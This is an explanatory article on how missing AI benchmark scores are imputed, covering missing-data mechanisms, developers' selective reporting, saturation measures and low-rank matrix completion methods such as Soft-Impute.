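# Filling missing scores in tables of AI models and benchmarks, and what it does to estimates of progress

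## Tables of model scores and why most cells are empty

Imputing benchmark scores means estimating what an AI model would have scored on a test that nobody ran on it, or whose result nobody published. Researchers do this because there are hundreds of language models and hundreds of tests, and most pairings have no public score. Anyone who wants to rank the models, count the abilities behind their scores or measure how fast the field is progressing has to decide how to handle the missing scores, and that decision can change the result.

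A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. AIME 2025, for instance, consists of 30 competition mathematics problems, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Software called a harness puts the questions to the model and marks the replies, and different harnesses can give the same model very different scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has two published scores on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, because the harnesses differed. Reasoning effort and access to tools also affect scores, so careful collectors record them. A sample record in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives GPT-5.2 a score of 100 on AIME 2025 with no tools and reasoning effort at "xhigh", and also keeps a conflicting score of 99 from another document.

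Most benchmark scores are percentages. The data behind that paper, Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, also include a programming contest rating, a speech recognition error rate (lower is better) and the Vending-Bench 2 score, which is a simulated shop's bank balance in dollars after a year.

A score matrix is a table with a row for each model, a column for each benchmark, and a score in each cell where somebody has measured one. The coverage of the matrix, or of a single row or column, is the share of its cells that hold a measured score.

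### Why one number per model

A single column of the matrix compares only the models that took that test, and only over a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research institute Epoch AI with Google DeepMind, points out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both probably ace WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Neither benchmark can measure the distance from GPT-2 to o3. A common scale for all the models could, and adding release dates would also give a capability trend, which is the slope of estimated capability against time. Ho and colleagues estimate that slope at 0.55 of their units a year for models that set a record when they came out, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. At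 that rate, a year's progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues say that describing a model with one number is inaccurate and that they do it for simplicity. The main argument for using one number is that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 in a subset of benchmarks where every pair had at least five models in common. It cites this agreement as the motive for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score per model. Epoch AI also notes that some of the agreement arises because models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test.

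### Saturation and the logit

A benchmark that has become too easy is usually called "saturated". In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again.

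To measure this, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. They then compute an index, exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions as the effective test size, so that huge benchmarks don't dominate. A 400-question test therefore has an effective size of 20. If its best score is 95% and its fifth-best is 92%, the standard error is 7.8 points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which falls in their "high" band. With the full 400 questions, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the index 0.05, which is "low".

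Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half of 60 language benchmarks are saturated on their default setting, and that older benchmarks are saturated more often. The finding about age looks more robust than the overall share. When they switched to the full test size, the benchmarks stayed in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, though most of the rest moved to a neighbouring one.

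Percentage scores compress differences near 0% and 100%, so analysts often use the logit to spread them out. The logit of a score s, in percent, is the natural logarithm of s / (100 − s). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of 2.2, and 99% has a logit of 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds 2.4 logits, while going from 50% to 59% adds less than 0.4. This fits the intuition that going from ten errors in a hundred to one is a large improvement.

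However, the logit also stretches noise. On a 30-problem test, one more correct answer raises a model's score by 0.13 logits if it had 15 right and by 0.73 if it had 28 right. A perfect score has no finite logit, so anyone using the transform must first lower such scores to slightly below 100, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos do.

The logit also simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose the score rises along an S-shaped curve as a model's capability increases relative to a benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. In the simplest version of that curve, the logit of the score equals capability minus difficulty.

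### Two real tables

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who work at Microsoft Research, built their matrix for BenchPress, a program that predicts missing scores. They started with a few well-known recent models and read every official source on each, such as release posts and technical reports. These sources usually include competitors' scores too, so the researchers added each newly mentioned model to their list and repeated the process until they found no new ones. They then filled what gaps they could from a fixed list of leaderboards.

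In May 2026, the resulting table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells, a coverage of 7.6%. Some rows and columns were near-copies, such as one model at two reasoning settings, which would have made missing scores look easier to predict than they are. Merging them left 181 models and 304 benchmarks, with coverage still at 7.6%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then removed models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8, and repeated the check until all that remained met these minimums. They had to repeat it because removing a benchmark also removes a score from each model tested on it, which can leave some of those models with fewer than 15. The remaining matrix had 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of its cells. That works out to 58% of the original scores in 19% of the original cells.

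Other limits give quite different tables:

| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 16 | 112 | 70 | 2,246 | 28.6% |
| 15 | 8 | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| 15 | 12 | 61 | 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% |
| 20 | 8 | 49 | 110 | 1,885 | 35.0% |
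| 20 | 12 | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |
| 20 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Keeping the minimum at 15 scores per model and raising the minimum per benchmark from 8 to 16 roughly doubles the share of cells that are filled, but removes 31 models, 80 benchmarks and about half the scores. More than half the cells are still empty. With minimums of 20 and 16, deletions push more models and benchmarks below the minimums until none are left. Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their own setting a practical balance and say that others are equally reasonable. Any such filter favours models and benchmarks with many reported scores, so those that remain are not a random sample of the full table.

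Collecting more scores doesn't necessarily fill a larger share of the table. By late August 2026 the same project had 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores, or 4.3% coverage before filtering. The old limits of 15 and 8 now gave a matrix of 129 by 253 with 15.0% of cells filled, down from 23.3% three months earlier. The number of benchmarks had more than doubled, and the number of cells had grown faster than the number of scores. The largest public collection is even emptier. Batzner and colleagues had gathered over 200,000 results by May 2026, but for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. That makes about 50 million cells, of which around 0.4% are filled, or less if some results are duplicates.

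Ho and colleagues used a table of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 19% of the cells are filled. That share is close to the one in the filtered BenchPress matrix, but the average model has only about 7 scores, compared with 31 in BenchPress. Epoch AI ran a few of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up and took the other scores from outside sources, where the set-up often varies from model to model. The filter was also less strict, since a model needed only four scores to stay in.

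Epoch AI has since enlarged the table for its index. In September 2026, its *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and gave ECI scores for 264 models, all released in 2023 or later. Epoch AI rescales the raw percentages before fitting. Blind guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a score of 25% counts as zero. If a known share of a benchmark's questions is faulty, Epoch AI also lowers the score that counts as 100%. If a model has several scores on one benchmark from different settings, Epoch AI uses the highest.

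### The staircase

These tables tend to lack scores for new models on old benchmarks and for old models on new benchmarks. When models are sorted by release date from top to bottom and benchmarks from left to right, the filled cells mostly run down the diagonal. Epoch AI notes that evaluations are sparse "especially for benchmarks released far apart in time", and Zeng and Papailiopoulos observe that developers often report newer models on different benchmarks from the older ones.

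Developers have little to gain from running a new model on a test that every model passes, and few people go back to run a retired model on a test it would fail, so these cells usually stay empty. Developers also have many tests to choose from. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025.

The staircase isn't perfectly regular. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench, a reading test that uses long stories, only has results for models from December 2024 onwards.

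Researchers can compare benchmarks from different periods by using models that were scored on both an older and a newer one. This is known as linking, and there are often few such models. When Ho and colleagues tried to compare each of their 38 benchmarks with METR's measurements, 20 had fewer than five models in common with METR's list.

### Six models and two benchmarks

A made-up example, small enough to check by hand, has the same pattern. Six models come out at equal intervals with true capabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so real progress is one unit per release. The old benchmark has difficulty 1 and the new one has difficulty 4. The logit of a score is capability minus difficulty, with no noise. Evaluators ran the old benchmark on models 1 to 4 and the new one on models 3 to 6.

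| Model | True capability | Old benchmark, logit | New benchmark, logit | Old benchmark, % | New benchmark, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | empty | 26.9 | empty |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | empty | 50.0 | empty |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 73.1 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 88.1 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 4 | empty | 0 | empty | 50.0 |
| 6 | 5 | empty | 1 | empty | 73.1 |

Eight of the twelve cells hold a score, a much larger share than in any real table above, and models 3 and 4 link the two benchmarks because they have scores on both. An analyst would see only these scores, not the column of true capabilities. Because the example is artificial, we also know the missing values. On the old benchmark, models 5 and 6 would have logits of 3 and 4, or scores of 95.3% and 98.2%. On the new one, models 1 and 2 would have logits of −4 and −3, or scores of 1.8% and 4.7%.

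Averaging only the scores each model has gives misleading comparisons. Models 2 and 5 both average 50%, although model 5 is three units more capable, because model 2 was scored on the easy test and model 5 on the hard one.

Analysts can handle the missing scores in three broad ways. The first is to keep only complete rows, which here leaves models 3 and 4. In the filtered BenchPress matrix, at most seven models have scores on the same ten benchmarks. The second is to replace each of the four gaps with an estimate computed from the eight measured scores, then analyse the full table as if every score had been measured. The third is to leave the gaps empty and fit a statistical model to the measured scores, finding the six capabilities and two difficulties that best reproduce them.

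## How gaps in evaluation coverage differ from gaps in observational data

Filling the gaps and fitting a model to the measured scores both use existing scores to compensate for missing ones. Whether that works depends on why the scores are missing. Statisticians have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for surveys and medical trials. Their categories of missing data also apply to tables of benchmark scores, though not perfectly.

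### Rubin's three mechanisms

The standard classification of gaps in data goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. It sorts gaps by what the chance of a gap depends on.

Values are missing completely at random if the chance that a value is missing depends on nothing in the data, observed or unobserved. For example, if a hospital technician drops a tray of blood samples, the patients whose results are lost are no different, on average, from the rest. Benchmark scores would be missing in the same way if an evaluator could afford to run only half of the model-benchmark pairs and chose them at random.

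Values are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on observed data. In a trial, older patients may miss more follow-up visits. If the records give everyone's age, and patients of the same age have the same blood pressure on average whether or not they turn up, the missing readings are missing at random. A leaderboard has gaps of this kind if its maintainers skip an easy mathematics test for any model that scored above 90% on a harder one, because the harder test's score is in the table.

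Values are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the unseen value even after accounting for the observed data. In a survey, people with high incomes may be less willing to report their income than others of the same age, job and district. Likewise, a developer may run a benchmark, see a low score and leave it out of the release post.

Rubin also worked out when an analyst can leave the cause of the gaps out of the calculation. If scores are missing at random, the probability of the whole record splits into two factors:

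p(measured scores and pattern of gaps) = p(measured scores) × p(pattern of gaps, given the measured scores)

Only p(measured scores) depends on the capabilities and difficulties that the analyst wants to estimate. The values that maximize this factor therefore also maximize the whole product, and the analyst can ignore the other factor. Statisticians call such gaps ignorable, provided that the quantities governing the gaps are separate from those governing the scores. If scores are missing not at random, the pattern of gaps depends on unmeasured scores, the product no longer splits this way, and the analyst needs a model of how the gaps arose.

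A poor method can still give wrong estimates when the gaps are ignorable. In the six-model example, the gaps depend only on release order, yet averaging each model's available scores gives models 2 and 5 the same result. The guarantee covers methods that fit a statistical model to all the measured scores together, and it assumes that the statistical model is correct.

A table can't show by itself whether its gaps are ignorable, because that depends on the missing scores. Suppose the developer of model 4, whose capability is 3, runs it on four more benchmarks, all of difficulty 3. Its general capability implies 50% on each, but it is better at some subjects than others, so the logits are 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, or scores of 64.6%, 55.0%, 45.0% and 35.4%. The developer publishes the top two. From these two scores alone, an analyst who knows the difficulties would estimate a capability of 3.4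 and fill both gaps with 59.9%, which is 15 points too high for one and 24 for the other. The usual check is to hide each published score and predict it from the other, and here that would give an error of less than 10 points.

### Why the cells are empty

The table below lists the mechanism that best fits each common cause of an empty cell when the analyst has the release dates and the models' other scores.

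| Why the cell is empty | Likely mechanism | Could someone still run the test? |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark did not exist when the model came out | At random, given release dates | Usually, if the model is still available |
| Evaluators dropped the benchmark once models saturated it | At random, given earlier scores | Usually |
| The run cost too much | At random, given prices and other scores | Yes, at that cost |
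| The developer withdrew the model | At random, given dates and other scores | Only if the weights are public |
| Evaluators put frontier models first | At random, given other scores | Usually |
| The developer left out a weak result | Not at random | Usually, by an outsider |
| The test does not apply to the model | None, as there is no score to be missing | No |

Most of these assignments are open to dispute. Whether a benchmark existed when a model came out depends partly on how well models were already doing, because people build new benchmarks when models do too well on the old ones. Some builders deliberately collect questions that current models get wrong, as they did for Adversarial NLI, a language test in the data of Ho and colleagues. Older models would mostly do badly on tests designed to be hard for later ones, and the gaps are ignorable only if dates and other scores predict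 how badly.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a gap attributed to saturation depends on the missing score. The collection from which Ho and colleagues took their data prioritizes benchmarks that are widely used, economically relevant and not yet saturated, and Epoch AI also wants the tests it runs itself to be easy to run. Those decisions rest on public scores. But a developer whose new model scores 96% on a test where the old one scored 97% may also call the test saturated and leave it out, in which case the unseen score caused the gap.

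Ho and colleagues included some of these gaps in the simulated data they used to test whether their method could detect a speed-up in progress. They ran each simulated model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, then discarded scores outside set limits, for example below 5% or above 95%. The scores left out by the random choice are missing completely at random, but those discarded by the limits are technically missing not at random, because whether a score was kept depended on its value. The simulation doesn't include developers withholding disappointing scores within those limits, such as 60%.

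Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days. The cost depends mainly on the length of the tasks and the price of the model. Expensive models tend to be strong ones, so gaps caused by cost can be related to the missing scores, and a score matrix doesn't usually record prices. On long tasks with tools, the cost can also depend on how well the model is doing, because a model that gets stuck may keep going until it has used up its budget.

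Developers usually withdraw a model because a better one has replaced it, and release dates and other scores predict this fairly well. If they withdraw it because of a fault that the missing test would have exposed, the gap is not ignorable.

The preference for frontier models affects which models are in the table as well as which scores are missing. Ho and colleagues concentrated on highly cited models, and a little over half of the models in their data meet Epoch AI's definition of a notable model. Models can qualify in several ways, such as having more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users or a record score on a recognised benchmark. Ho and colleagues also left out the many special set-ups built around models for the coding test SWE-bench Verified, partly because these rarely have scores on anything else. Scores can still be missing at random if researchers choose models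 by their published scores, but may not be if they choose models by a reputation based on private tests or users' experience that the table doesn't record.

A weak result that a developer leaves out is the clearest case of missing not at random, but an outsider can rarely tell whether that happened or the developer never ran the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count 40 language benchmarks in the Qwen3.5 report and 43 benchmarks in the Kimi K2.5 report, so developers clearly run many tests. But hundreds of benchmarks are in circulation, so a missing score on any one of them is weak evidence that the developer withheld a result.

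Scores from other sources can fill some of these gaps. About half the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept come from sources other than the model's provider. But these sources include rival developers, who publish competitors' scores next to their own and have reason to pick tests on which their own model wins. When sources disagree about a score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer a release post to a leaderboard, although they warn that developers' own figures may be too optimistic.

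### How this differs from surveys and trials

Many missing benchmark scores can still be measured, because anyone with the model's weights, or paid access to it, can run the test now, though withdrawn models are out of reach. Gaps in observational data are usually permanent. A survey researcher can't normally find out what a non-respondent earns, and if a patient drops out in week six, nobody can go back and take her blood pressure in week twelve. An evaluator could therefore test the assumption about the gaps by drawing empty cells at random, running those tests and comparing the results with the predictions. Survey organisations sometimes do something similar when they send their best interviewers back to a random sample of non-respondents. If prediction errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, about 100 cells would be enough to estimate the average error to within 2 points either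 way, with 95% confidence.

The two kinds of gap also differ in who withholds the data. Survey respondents and patients mostly withhold data about themselves, individually, and have no stake in how the analysis turns out. A developer can see a model's score before deciding whether to publish it, knows what its rivals scored and has a commercial interest in the comparison. A closer medical parallel is a drug company that leaves a disappointing trial unpublished, which leads anyone who averages the published trials to overrate the drug.

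The gaps in a benchmark table also follow release date, the variable whose effect analysts want to estimate. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, though drop-out may still differ between the groups. A benchmark table is more like a survey of how attitudes change with age that asks people under 40 one set of questions and people over 40 another, with only a few people around 40 answering both. Recording everyone's age would make the gaps ignorable in Rubin's sense, but it would not show how people over 40 would answer the questions put to younger people. Such data lack what statisticians call overlap, which requires every kind of cell to have some chance of being measured. Without overlap, the estimates depend on the curve the analyst assumes between capability and score.

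Finally, some cells have no true value, although Rubin's scheme assumes that every missing cell has one. VideoMME, a benchmark in Ho and colleagues' data, tests video understanding, so a text-only model has no score on it. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who die before a follow-up, since their quality of life on that date doesn't exist. A program that fills every cell will still put a number in this one, but the number can only describe an imaginary version of the model that takes video. A company choosing a product for video work could reasonably enter zero instead, but a zero would mislead someone measuring reasoning.

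It isn't always clear whether a missing score could have been measured. Ho and colleagues use Fiction.liveBench results for texts of 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while GPT-2 can take in only about 1,000 at once. An evaluator could shorten the stories to fit, but it's debatable whether that would still be the same test.

Even an ordinary cell doesn't have one exact true value. Scores differ between harnesses, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that repeated runs can also differ by 1 to 3 points. They therefore describe their predictions as what the public record would suggest, which may not be what a controlled re-run would find. Blood pressure readings vary too, but a clinical trial has a protocol for taking them.

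### Planned gaps in educational testing

Educational testing is the closest parallel to benchmark tables, because examiners often leave gaps on purpose. The National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States gives each pupil only a small part of its questions and assigns the booklets at random, so the unasked questions are missing completely at random. Adaptive tests choose each question based on a pupil's earlier answers, which makes the data missing at random. Evaluators do something similar when they move strong models on to harder benchmarks. The staircase also has an equivalent in tests for different ages. Ten-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds sit different papers, and test makers link them by repeating some questions in the papers for neighbouring years.

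Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the ECI uses item response theory, a family of statistical models developed to compare students who took exams of different difficulty. But examiners decide in advance which questions each student won't get, and they make sure that different exams share enough questions. Nobody plans the public record of AI scores as a whole, and AI developers, unlike students, can choose which results to report.

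### Epoch AI's check for selective reporting

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might cherry-pick the scores they report and that relying on those scores alone could bias its estimates. To reduce this bias, it adds its own test runs and results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model scores well. This should help most with well-known models, which independent evaluators are most likely to test.

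Ho and colleagues tried to measure this problem and a related one, that developers may train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a score on it. Benchmarks that none of them report tend to be newer and harder, so they kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. They then compared the nine remaining optimized-for benchmarks with the ten others that had scores for the most models.

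Ho and colleagues then estimated the models' capabilities separately from each set. A capability scale has no natural zero or unit, so two sets of estimates are comparable only if they share an anchor, a benchmark whose difficulty and slope the analyst fixes in both. They used each benchmark as the anchor in turn, adding it to the set it didn't belong to, and averaged the results. They mention 19 benchmarks but 20 anchors, without explaining the difference. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for set.

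To see whether chance could explain this, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks into two random sets 100 times for each anchor and recalculated the difference each time. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. It averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 across anchors. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting.

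This is somewhat reassuring about the long-run trend. Ho and colleagues equate 0.12 units with a sixth of a year's progress, although at their headline rate of 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth. It is less reassuring about rankings, because their ten best models all lie within about 0.2 units of each other.

The test could have missed quite a large effect, which is the main reason its result doesn't show that the gaps are harmless. If the differences from random splits follow a bell curve around zero, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the measured difference needed to be roughly 0.19 to 0.26 units to count as significant, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided. That is four to six months of progress at the headline rate. For the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units. Using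 many anchors doesn't add much power, since all the comparisons reuse the same benchmarks.

The check also doesn't look at individual missing scores. A benchmark counts as optimized-for if any developer has reported a score on it at least once. If that developer publishes the score for a strong model and withholds it for a weak one, the benchmark's label stays the same. Epoch AI itself runs three of the nine optimized-for benchmarks (FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified), so a score may be available there even if the developer doesn't report one. The comparison is probably better evidence of training for the test than of withheld results.

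It would also miss any advantage that all models share. Suppose every published logit on some benchmark is 0.3 too high because all developers train for it or all withhold their worse results. With the simple version of the curve, the fit will then estimate the benchmark as 0.3 easier and leave the capability estimates unchanged. An advantage can show up as a difference between the two sets only if it is larger for some models than for others.

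A significant result would also have been ambiguous, because models might be better at the kinds of tasks developers report, even if no one withheld a score. Developers tend to report benchmarks for coding, mathematics and computer use, while the other benchmarks include geography from photographs, story writing and a factory-building game. The check also used the least-squares fit from the 2025 paper, whereas the current ECI combines item response theory with Bayesian modelling, so someone would have to repeat the check on the current index to know how it behaves.

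### Gaps made by random sampling

If evaluators create the gaps themselves by random sampling, they can measure the error in the filled cells and subtract it. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, do this with a table of models by prompts, where a prompt is a single test question or task. They have nearly complete results for older models and want the average score of a new one without running it on every prompt. They run it on a random sample of prompts, predict its scores on the others from the older models' results, and then correct the average:

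estimated average = average prediction over all prompts + average of (true score − prediction) over the sampled prompts

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the evaluator runs a new model on 100 of them. The model's predicted scores average 70% over all 1,000 prompts and 71% over the 100 sampled ones. Its actual average on the sample is 66%, so the predictions there are 5 points too high. Subtracting 5 points from the overall 70% gives a corrected estimate of 65%. If the evaluator had only replaced the 100 sampled predictions with true scores, the average would have been 69.5%, which still contains nearly all the error.

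The correction works because the 100 prompts were chosen at random, so the average error on them is a fair estimate of the average error on all the prompts. The predictions don't need to be good. If they are useless, a version of the method that scales them down falls back to the ordinary sample average. A program that has been given a score will predict it too well, so Fisch and colleagues divide the sampled prompts into groups and hide each group's scores while predicting them.

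On five sets of evaluation data, including MMLU and SWE-bench, the method's 90% confidence intervals contained the true average close to 90% of the time, while intervals calculated from a filled table without the correction did not. When few prompts were sampled, the corrected intervals were on average over 20% narrower than those calculated from the sample alone. In one comparison, the method needed about 45% of the prompts to reach the precision that the ordinary method reached with 60%. Averaging the uncorrected filled table was sometimes less accurate than averaging only the sampled prompts.

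None of this applies to gaps that developers chose. In the example with model 4, the developer published the two scores that were above expectation, so the average error on those can't be used to estimate the error on the two it withheld. But the same arithmetic would apply to a table of models by benchmarks if somebody picked empty cells at random and ran those evaluations. It would correct the average of the filled cells, but not each individual cell.

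Uneven sampling is a milder problem than deliberate selection. Standard guarantees for filling a table assume that every cell has the same chance of being measured. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their data break this assumption because scores are far more common for popular models on popular benchmarks. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, deal with uneven sampling on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They use these votes to estimate a table of each model's ability in each kind of task. (A tensor is such a table, possibly with more than two dimensions, such as a third for language.) Well-known models and popular topics get many more votes than others.

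One of their remedies is inverse-probability weighting. They weight each comparison by its chance under even sampling divided by its actual chance, so a comparison that comes up twice as often as it should counts half as much. If the actual chances are unknown, they estimate them from the votes, which is feasible when the pattern is simple enough to describe with, for example, one popularity figure per model and one per topic.

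In a simulation with 200 models and 200 kinds of task, some of them about ten times as likely to come up as others, the weighted estimator's 95% intervals contained the true ability about 94% of the time. Using estimated chances instead of the true ones made almost no difference. Weighting reduced precision, because a few rare comparisons get very large weights. The typical standard error was 0.57, compared with 0.37 for another of the paper's estimators, which accounts for the uneven sampling without weights.

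Li and colleagues also used 81,150 real Arena votes on 30 models in ten categories, the largest of which had about seven times as many votes as the smallest. They tried to recover the abilities fitted to the full data using only a 20% subsample. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability in mathematics, the unweighted estimator's intervals contained the full-data value 93% of the time, and the weighted estimator's much wider intervals contained it 98.6% of the time. Because the subsample came from the same pool of votes, this test can't show whether the votes people chose to cast are representative of those they didn't cast.

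The weighting also needs overlap. Li and colleagues require every possible comparison to have a chance of being sampled that is not far from what it would be if all comparisons were equally likely. A public table of benchmark scores breaks this rule wherever nobody runs old models on new tests, because the chance is then zero and the weight would be infinite. Weighting also fails for withheld results, because the chance of publication depends on the missing score, and that dependence can't be estimated from the published scores alone.

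## How low-rank methods fill the empty cells

In the six-model example, models 3 and 4 have scores on both benchmarks, which is enough to fill all four empty cells. Each has a logit 3 higher on the old benchmark than on the new one (1 against −2, and 2 against −1). If that difference holds for every model, model 5, with a logit of 0 on the new benchmark, would get 3 on the old one, and model 6 would get 4. Models 1 and 2 would get −4 and −3 on the new benchmark. These four logits convert to 95.3%, 98.2%, 1.8% and 4.7%, which are the true values.

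This arithmetic has to be done on the logit scale because in percentages it can give impossible scores. Models 3 and 4 also happen to have equal gaps in percentages, at 61.2 points. Adding 61.2 points to model 5's 50% would give it 111% on the old benchmark, and subtracting 61.2 points from model 1's 26.9% would give it −34% on the new one.

It also assumes that logits on both benchmarks rise with capability at the same rate. An analyst could instead estimate the slope by drawing a line through the two shared models. Without noise, both methods give the same answers. Suppose noise had raised model 4's logit on the old benchmark from 2 to 2.2. With equal slopes, the average gap becomes 3.1 and model 6 gets 4.1 instead of 4. The fitted line has a slope of 1.2 and gives model 6 a logit of 4.6. A more flexible method needs more shared models to keep such errors small. One regression method that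 Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried skips any pair of benchmarks with fewer than five models in common, so it would leave all four cells empty.

### Two thin matrices

In a large table, most pairs of benchmarks share few models, so low-rank methods use all the measured cells at once. They describe each model with R numbers and each benchmark with R numbers, where R is small, and estimate a cell by multiplying matching numbers and adding up:

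score of model m on benchmark b ≈ u_m1 × v_b1 + u_m2 × v_b2 + … + u_mR × v_bR

The models' numbers form a matrix U with one row per model and only R columns, and the benchmarks' numbers form a matrix V with one row per benchmark and R columns. Multiplying U by Vᵀ (V with its rows and columns swapped) gives the estimated table, which has a value in every cell.

Much of this technique comes from recommending films. *Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices* (Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2009) uses the example of the Netflix competition, which had 480,000 viewers and 18,000 films but ratings in only 1.2% of the cells. The few numbers assigned to each viewer could represent their taste for different genres, and those assigned to each film could represent how strongly it belongs to each genre. For AI, a model's numbers could represent abilities such as coding or recall, and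 a benchmark's numbers could represent how much it draws on each ability.

The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the factors represent abilities, though. Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues (2014) point out in *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares* that an analyst can rotate the model and benchmark factors together without changing their product or the penalty on their size. The rotation changes the supposed abilities but not the predicted scores.

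With R = 2, fitting the filtered BenchPress matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks means estimating 434 numbers (168 for the models and 266 for the benchmarks) from 2,604 measured scores. That is an average of six scores per estimated number, but the scores are unevenly spread.

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the smallest R for which a product of this kind reproduces every cell exactly. The complete table of logits in the six-model example has rank 2, because each cell is capability × 1 + 1 × (−difficulty). Subtracting each benchmark's true average leaves both columns as −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and reduces the rank to 1. Real scores contain noise, which usually raises the exact rank to the maximum the table's shape allows, so researchers call a score matrix low-rank when some matrix of low rank comes close to it.

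The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a complete table as a sum of layers. Each layer is a column of numbers for the models times a row of numbers for the benchmarks, multiplied by a strength called a singular value. The columns of different layers are at right angles to each other, and so are the rows. Adding up only the R strongest layers gives the matrix of rank R that is closest to the table, as measured by total squared error.

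The complete six-model table has singular values of 5.9 and 5.2. After centring, they are 5.9 and 0, so one layer describes the whole table. Applying the SVD to a table with centred columns is principal component analysis (PCA), and the layers are its components.

The six-model table has only two columns, so its rank can't exceed 2, and a method with two free factors could fill the gaps with any values and still fit the measured scores. In general, it takes at least R scores to determine a model's R numbers, and more if the scores are noisy.

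### Soft-Impute

The SVD needs a complete table, but the point of using it here is to complete one. Soft-Impute, the algorithm of Mazumder and colleagues, gets round this by guessing the missing values and improving the guess:

1. Put a zero in every empty cell. If the analyst has centred the columns, zero is the benchmark's average.
2. Compute the SVD of the filled table.
3. Subtract a fixed amount λ from every singular value, replace any negative results with zero, and add the layers up again.
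4. Copy the new values into the empty cells and restore the measured scores in the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values stop changing.

Step 3 removes weak layers and shrinks the strong ones. Mazumder and colleagues start with a large λ, which leaves few layers, and use each solution as the starting guess for the next smaller λ. An analyst can then choose the λ whose solution best predicts a set of hidden scores.

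The procedure minimises the following quantity, where Z is the estimated table:

½ × Σ over measured cells (x_mb − z_mb)² + λ × (sum of the singular values of Z)

Mazumder and colleagues replace the rank with the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits the data is computationally very hard when the gaps follow an arbitrary pattern. The nuclear norm makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also the overall minimum, and they prove that their algorithm converges to it. They also argue against forcing the estimate to match every measured score exactly, because it would then fit the noise.

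A related algorithm, Hard-Impute, keeps the strongest R layers at full strength and discards the rest. It stays closer to the data, but the optimization problem it solves isn't convex, so a bad starting guess can leave it stuck at a poor solution. The method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos call Soft-Impute is Hard-Impute in the original terminology, because it keeps the top two layers unshrunk.

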